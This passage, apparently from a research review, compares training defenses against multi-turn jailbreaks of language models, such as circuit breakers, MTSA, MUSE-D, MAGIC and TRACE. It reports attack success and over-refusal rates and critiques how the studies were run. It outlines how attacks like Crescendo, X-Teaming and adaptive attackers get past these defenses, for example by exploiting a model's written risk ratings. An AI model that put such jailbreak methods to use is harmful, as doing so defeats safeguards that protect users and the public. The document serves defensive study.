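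The training objective made a large difference on other models. With the same attacks, ActorAttack's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B was 52.0% after SFT and 54.5% after DPO, but 23.5% after circuit breakers. On a version of Llama 8B trained to reason at length before answering, circuit breakers lowered the rate only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while SFT lowered it to 44.5% and X-Boundary to 34.0%. Each method had its own learning rate and number of training steps, so some of these differences could come from those settings rather than the objective.

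In the circuit-breaker training data, according to their appendix, Lu and colleagues paired each new harmful answer with the original one-message request, not with the conversation that had produced it. If so, the training included harmful answers from multi-turn attacks but not the attacks' gradual build-up. Bullwinkel and colleagues had suggested that this build-up makes a harmful answer look ordinary to the model. The improvement would then have to come from something else, perhaps the greater variety of harmful text.

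Crescendo would be the most relevant test, but the papers' results on it can't be compared. Both teams started from the same Llama model, yet before any defense was added, Crescendo succeeded 34.0% of the time in the tests by Lu and colleagues and 64.2% in those by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues showed that Crescendo's strength depends heavily on how the attacker writes its messages. Circuit breakers with single-turn data lowered the success rate to 18.0% in Lu and colleagues' tests, but only to 54.2% in Bullwinkel and colleagues'. Adding the SafeMTData material lowered Lu and colleagues' rate to 10.0%.

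The samples are also small. Lu and colleagues' Crescendo rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 attacks per model, so the drop from 18% to 10% would mean four fewer successful attacks. Running one strong Crescendo attacker against both sets of circuit breakers would do much to settle the question.

### A different attacker

Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SafeMTData and attacked it with X-Teaming. By the measures that earlier researchers had used, the training looked like a success. ActorAttack reached only 21.4% of HarmBench goals, compared with 79.0% on the original model, and Crescendo reached 12.0% instead of 60.0%. X-Teaming reached 91.8%. Its rate against the original model was 85.5%, so the training gave no measurable protection against it. (The small rise may be chance.)

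The comparison favored X-Teaming in two ways. X-Teaming had ten plans per goal, up to seven turns per conversation and up to four rewrites of a failing message, whereas ActorAttack normally has three series of at most five questions. The researchers had also chosen X-Teaming's settings by testing alternatives on the same model they were attacking, although on separate goals.

In those trials, X-Teaming still reached 70.7% of the goals with rewriting switched off, but only 19.5% when conversations were also limited to two turns. Even without rewriting, X-Teaming was far more successful than the attack the model had trained on, provided the conversation could run long enough.

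This result seems to contradict the tests by Lu and colleagues, in which training on ActorAttack conversations also lowered the success of Red Queen and Crescendo. The attackers in those tests were probably weaker. Red Queen follows fixed scripts, and Crescendo used an old model to write its messages, whereas X-Teaming adapts to the target's replies. Some of the protection against the weaker attacks may also have come from over-refusal, which attackers can often get around if they are able to rephrase refused messages.

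Training on X-Teaming's own conversations helped more. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on general instruction data alone, on the same data with SafeMTData, and on the same data with about 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train. The table gives the ASR in percent:

| Model | Added safety data | X-Teaming | X-Teaming, larger budget | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
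| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 80.5 | – | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeMTData | 49.1 | 93.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 79.2 | – | 21.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SafeMTData | 77.4 | – | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | XGuard-Train | 40.9 | – | 18.2 |

Rahman and colleagues give the lower X-Teaming results for Llama in their text and the higher ones in their results table, with a note that the attacker had 50 plans, ten turns and five rewrites. The lower figures probably come from the standard budget of ten plans. The paper's headline claim of a 28.3% improvement over SafeMTData is based on the lower figures, because with them the average success rate of the two attacks falls from 29.0% to 20.8%.

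Llama's ASR was 93.7% with SafeMTData and 80.5% without safety data, but the two attackers probably had different budgets, because only the 93.7% has a note about a larger budget. The difference therefore doesn't show that SafeMTData made Llama more vulnerable. With XGuard-Train, the ASR was 22.6%, but an attacker allowed to try 50 plans achieved more than half of the goals.

The Qwen results are easier to interpret because the larger-budget note applies to none of them. On Qwen, each dataset mostly protected the model against the attack that had produced it. SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success rate by more than half but left X-Teaming's almost unchanged, while XGuard-Train nearly halved X-Teaming's and hardly affected ActorAttack's. XGuard-Train transferred better on Llama, where it cut ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%, though SafeMTData cut it further, to 8.9%.

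XGuard-Train is also much larger than SafeMTData, so its advantage against X-Teaming could come from the number of conversations, their variety or their source. Ren and colleagues gained little by adding more conversations from the same attack, which suggests that a larger number alone is not enough. Comparing a model trained on SafeMTData with one trained on the same number of XGuard-Train conversations would test whether size explains the advantage.

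Rahman and colleagues found little change in most general abilities. The exception was Qwen's score on grade-school math, which was 70% with general data alone, 63% with XGuard-Train and 33% with SafeMTData. The SafeMTData model's score on a harder math test rose slightly, so the drop to 33% may partly reflect how it formats its answers. With XGuard-Train, the XSTest error rate rose from 24.0% to 28.0% on Llama and fell from 34.9% to 27.8% on Qwen. Rahman and colleagues list this rate among the safety scores, and it is unclear how much of it is over-refusal.

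In *Into the Gray Zone*, Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller change in the attack. They attack models by first discussing a real paper on AI safety and then asking for the harmful material as an illustration. They trained two models on about 900 such conversations with safe answers, built around three research papers. They then repeated the attack with two other papers, keeping the method the same and drawing harmful goals from the same list of 100, so only the papers were new. The ASR fell from 100% to 66% on Qwen3-8B and from 83% to 74% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gains may be modest partly because the training set was small, and Hung and colleagues suggest enlarging it.

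## Training against changing attacks and training models to reason about the conversation

Attackers keep developing new methods after a model has trained on a fixed data set of attack conversations. X-Teaming, for instance, still jailbroke a Llama model that had trained on ActorAttack conversations. One response is to train the attacker as well, so each version of the defender faces attacks developed against the version before it.

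### Attacker and defender in turn

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a loop for conversations. They first fine-tuned a small open model, Zephyr-7B-beta, to be the attacker. Before each message in its training examples, the attacker writes a thought about how the target has responded and what to try next.

The loop then runs three times, with 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts in each round:

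1. The attacker talks to the target model for up to five turns per goal.
2. The researchers obtain a second, alternative reply at some of the target's turns. In the first round they do this by prompting for a safer version of a harmful reply. Later the target produces its own alternatives.
3. The conversation continues to its end from each of the two replies, and a reward model scores both endings for safety and helpfulness.
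4. The target trains on the difference between the two scores. The attacker trains with DPO to prefer messages that led to unsafe answers and that differ from its other attacks.

Because the score comes from the ending, a reply can count as bad without containing anything harmful, if it gave the attacker something to build on. Let *s* be the conversation so far, *r* and *r*′ the two replies, and *R* the score of the ending that followed each. The target's loss is

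( (1/η) [ log(π_new(*r* | *s*) / π_old(*r* | *s*)) − log(π_new(*r*′ | *s*) / π_old(*r*′ | *s*)) ] − [ *R*(*r*) − *R*(*r*′) ] )²

where π_old is the model at the start of the round, π_new is the model in training and η is a constant. Suppose η is 1 and the endings score 0.8 and 0.2. The loss reaches zero when training has made *r* about 1.8 times as likely relative to *r*′ as it was before, since log 1.8 is about 0.6. If both replies lead to equally good endings, the loss favors no change. Ordinary DPO lacks this feature, because it pushes every pair apart however small the difference between them.

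The third-round attacker's ASR fell from 74.5% to 23.5% on Zephyr and from 50.5% to 24.0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Guo and colleagues also tested Zephyr against two attacks that the loop had not used. ActorAttack's ASR fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and Red Queen's from 57.5% to 19.5%. These attacks were still somewhat familiar. The team designed its attacker around a survey of existing tactics, and in one of the team's examples the attacker poses as a police officer investigating a crime, much as Red Queen's scripts do.

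The attacker in the main test was also slightly out of date. In the published algorithm, both models update at the end of each round on that round's conversations, so the third-round attacker learned from the second-round target. Nobody trained an attacker against the finished model.

The paper's figures for over-refusal conflict. In its results table, the XSTest error rate falls on both models, from 28.3% to 23.1% on Zephyr, but according to the text, wrongful refusals rose by 5.62%.

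### Risky turns in the middle

MTSA examines how the conversation continues after a reply. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a search to find the turns where a conversation becomes dangerous. Its attacker tries many possible messages and continues the resulting conversations to the end. A turn's risk is *Q*/*N*, where *N* is the number of these conversations that pass through the turn and *Q* is the number of those that end in a harmful answer.

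The MUSE-D defense has the target model write safer versions of its final harmful answers and of any middle-turn replies whose risk exceeds a threshold. DPO then trains the model to prefer the safer versions. The harmful questions came from the BeaverTails data set, and the attacks were run on Llama-3-8B. The tests used HarmBench.

On Llama-3-8B, MUSE-D cut the success rate of the team's own attack from 36.0% to 1.5%. It also reduced the success of two attacks that weren't used to generate training data, ActorAttack from 14.0% to 1.0% and Chain of Attack from 11.0% to zero. But standard DPO lowered the three rates almost as much, to 3.5%, 4.0% and 1.0%. If each attack was tested on 200 goals, as rates in multiples of half a point suggest, then adding the middle turns to the training prevented only two to six more successes per attack.

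Qwen2.5-7B, which was not used to generate the data, gained more from training on the middle turns. ActorAttack's success rate against it fell from 57.0% to 38.5% with DPO and to 14.5% with MUSE-D. The success rate of the team's own attack fell from 78.5% to 54.5% with DPO and to 47.5% with MUSE-D, a smaller overall drop than ActorAttack's.

The two outside attacks seem to have been run in weak versions. ActorAttack succeeded on 14% of goals against the undefended Llama-3-8B here, compared with 58.5% in Lu and colleagues' tests and 78% in Ren and colleagues' tests. The four general benchmarks that Yan and colleagues used don't measure over-refusal.

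### The same objectives on identical data

Ma and colleagues retrained both methods on one shared set of conversations, which removes MTSA's changing attacker and leaves only the training objectives to compare. The table gives the share of replayed MHJ conversations that ended in an unsafe answer, and the share of harmless XSTest questions that the models refused, in percent:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, MHJ | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | Qwen3-8B, MHJ | Qwen3-8B, XSTest |
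|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 10.0 | 77.7 | 7.2 |
| DPO | 53.3 | 10.4 | 46.4 | 26.0 |
| MTSA | 52.9 | 10.8 | 29.1 | 38.4 |
| MUSE-D | 54.7 | 8.4 | 38.5 | 20.4 |

On Llama the three methods are practically indistinguishable. On Qwen, MTSA resisted far more of the human attacks than DPO, but it also refused more than a third of the harmless questions. MUSE-D did better than DPO on both measures, which is some evidence for training on middle turns. (Ma and colleagues had to change each method's settings to get these results on Qwen, so the comparison may depend on how well they tuned each one.)

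Ma and colleagues' method rewards only the last turn of a conversation. They also found that spreading the same reward over all the turns made the model less safe and less likely to refuse. Guo and colleagues had argued that training only on the last turn generalizes poorly. The two claims are compatible, because Guo and colleagues' method, MTSA, compares two replies at the same point in a conversation, whereas an evenly spread reward gives every turn the same credit whether or not it mattered.

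### Training on single messages

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also trains an attacker and a defender in alternation, but on single messages. The attacker rewrites a request to disguise it, and the defender answers. The data are 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. A judge model rewards the defender for safe answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward is mostly the negative of the defender's. Both learn by reinforcement learning. The model in training produces several outputs for the same input, and those that score above the group's average become more likely.

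Wen and colleagues prove that at the game's equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that the defender makes the best possible response to every prompt and that a refusal always counts as safe, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The proof doesn't show how close real training comes to this equilibrium.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR on one set of single-turn attacks fell from 36.5% to 2.3%, scored by the same judge that supplied the training rewards. The ASR for X-Teaming, which the defender had not seen in training, fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. These X-Teaming figures are the share of attack goals for which at least one of ten strategies worked. The success rate of individual attempts fell from 50.7% to 43.0%.

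In single-message tests of MAGIC, the main benefit of letting the attacker learn was less over-refusal. A defender trained against a frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 94.5% for full MAGIC. But its ASR on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, was lower, at 12.7% compared with 19.8%.

Single-turn data can transfer better than this. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used only 400 single-turn examples and adjusted how much each word of an answer counts in training. (Their method is unrelated to the reasoning method of the same name discussed next.) On Qwen-3.5-9B, Crescendo's success rate fell from 66.7% to 28.7%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 95.0% to 76.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. These results need some caution because the paper lists the same seven multi-turn rates,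 to two decimal places, for two undefended models, so at least one of those rows is presumably a copying error.

### Reasoning before each answer

All these methods train a model to give better replies without asking it to work out what the user is doing. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train it to write an assessment of the whole conversation before every answer. The assessment has four parts:

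1. The model lists any signs of manipulation, from a set of 11 that includes gradual escalation, claims of authority and splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces.
2. It makes the best case for an innocent reading of the conversation and for a hostile one, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It rates the risk of a jailbreak from 1 to 5.
4. It chooses an action. A rating of 1 or 2 means answering normally, 3 means answering with caution, and 4 or 5 means declining.

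The innocent reading is there to prevent over-refusal, by giving the model something to weigh against its suspicion.

For training, the researchers ran five attacks, including Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, to produce 4,000 conversations. They added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones that build up to a question on a sensitive subject. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example assessments. Supervised fine-tuning taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the format. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for an accurate risk rating, for finding the right signs and, most heavily, for an answer that suited the correct action. It penalized a rating one point too low twice as heavily as a rating one point too high.

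Miah and colleagues tested the result on 120 harmful behaviors that they had kept out of training, using seven attacks. Two of the attacks, Foot-In-The-Door and one called AMA, were also absent from training. For comparison they tested X-Guard, a model trained on XGuard-Train; Red-Queen-Guard; and STAIR, which learns to reason about the safety of single prompts by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on individual reasoning steps. The attack columns give the percentage of behaviors for which the attack succeeded, and the last column gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model fully answered, averaged over PHTest and XSTest:

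| Model | Average of seven attacks | X-Teaming | Foot-In-The-Door | AMA | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.9 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 48.3 | 93.0 |
| X-Guard | 44.4 | 58.3 | 37.5 | 23.3 | 87.5 |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.5 | 30.8 | 47.5 | 28.3 | 78.8 |
| STAIR | 31.4 | 44.2 | 24.2 | 20.0 | 53.1 |
| TRACE, fine-tuning only | 29.0 | 38.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 | 90.1 |
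| TRACE | 14.5 | 20.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 93.3 |

TRACE has the lowest average ASR and answers as many harmless requests as the undefended model. X-Guard still failed on 58.3% of behaviors against X-Teaming, the attack that generated its training data. The training recipe also reduced the average ASR on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

TRACE's lead over STAIR is smaller on the two unfamiliar attacks, at one behavior out of 120 on AMA and five on Foot-In-The-Door. Most of its advantage in the average comes from attacks it had trained on, especially ICON, which succeeded on 69.2% of behaviors against STAIR and 1.7% against TRACE. On the unfamiliar attacks, TRACE's main advantage is that it matched STAIR's resistance without refusing nearly half of the harmless requests, as STAIR did. However, those requests were all single questions, as in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

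TRACE's training data also covered more kinds of attack than X-Guard's or Red-Queen-Guard's, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from the reasoning. Ma and colleagues kept the data fixed. Their models briefly assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. In one version, the reward is based on whether the decision matches the conversation's known label, without a judge. Qwen3-8B trained this way gave unsafe answers to 24.8% of the MHJ conversations, compared with 64.4% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. It also refused more of XSTest's harmless questions, 26.4% compared with 17.6%.

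They also removed parts of the format. Without the stated decision, the model did worse on MHJ than the undefended Llama, even though it still wrote an assessment. Removing the assessment did much less damage, most of which was increased over-refusal. If this carries over to TRACE, the resistance comes mainly from committing to an action, and weighing the two readings mainly helps the model choose the right one.

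### How much harder TRACE makes an attack

Miah and colleagues also estimated the effort needed for a successful jailbreak by dividing the average effort per behavior by the ASR. They measured effort in turns for some attacks and in repeated attempts for others. With TRACE, a successful jailbreak took 3.1 times as much effort as on the undefended model for AMA, 6.4 times as much for X-Teaming and 122 times as much for ICON.

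Much of the increase follows directly from the lower ASR. X-Teaming's success rate fell by a factor of about 4.4, so the number of turns it spent on each behavior must have grown by a factor of only about 1.5. Attackers can also still make progress by trying repeatedly. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated single-turn attack that generates its own strategies, broke TRACE on 11.7% of behaviors within three tries and 38.3% within ten.

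No human attackers took part in these tests. Several of the automated attacks respond to the target's replies, but none was designed to defeat TRACE or given information about how it works. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the 11 signs could write messages that avoid them.

### Attackers who know the defense

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, choosing an attack to suit each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

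Circuit breakers were among the twelve defenses. The attacker was a language model without safety training that was given the methods section of the circuit-breaker paper. For each HarmBench goal, it had 32 sessions of five tries each, and after each try it saw the target's response and a score. Reinforcement learning then updated the attacker model. Its attack success rate was 100%, compared with an average of 3.8% in the original paper's tests.

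The attacker's score depended partly on the probability that the target model assigned to the harmful text. This gave the attacker an advantage over a person at a chat window, who can't see the model's internal probabilities, though users of open-weight models can.

This result is only indirect evidence about conversations. The attacker revised one message at a time and seems to have sent each version as a separate prompt, which would make the attack single-turn. The study tested only one other defense, an optimized system prompt, against jailbreaks. The other ten tests concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes for someone else, such as an email. Over 500 people also competed to break some of the defenses, and together they beat every challenge, but those challenges were all prompt injections too.

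Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed to protect models against new ones. Models became robust only when training included a continuing search for new attacks, and only against the kind of attack searched for. MTSA, MAGIC and latent adversarial training all do some version of this, so there is more reason to expect robustness from them than from fine-tuning on a fixed data set. The natural test would be to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it, giving the attacker a description of the defense and a large budget.

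TRACE might be especially vulnerable to such a test when users can run the model themselves. Nasr and colleagues broke several filters by feeding the filter's own confidence score back to the attacker, and an attacker could use the risk rating that TRACE writes out at every turn in the same way. A user who controls the model's output could also replace its decision. When Ma and colleagues overwrote the decision in their own models, the safety of the reply changed with it, although training had made the replies more resistant to overwriting. A company that hosts the model can hide the assessment and prevent users from editing it.

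### Commercial models

The resistance of commercial models is harder to credit to training. Cisco's May 2026 tests left out system prompts and content filters, but Cisco had no versions of the models without safety training to compare. A developer may also run checks behind its interface that an outside tester can't switch off. *IH-Challenge* compares GPT-5-Mini before and after one kind of training, so it is better evidence that training helped, though only with defending priority rules.
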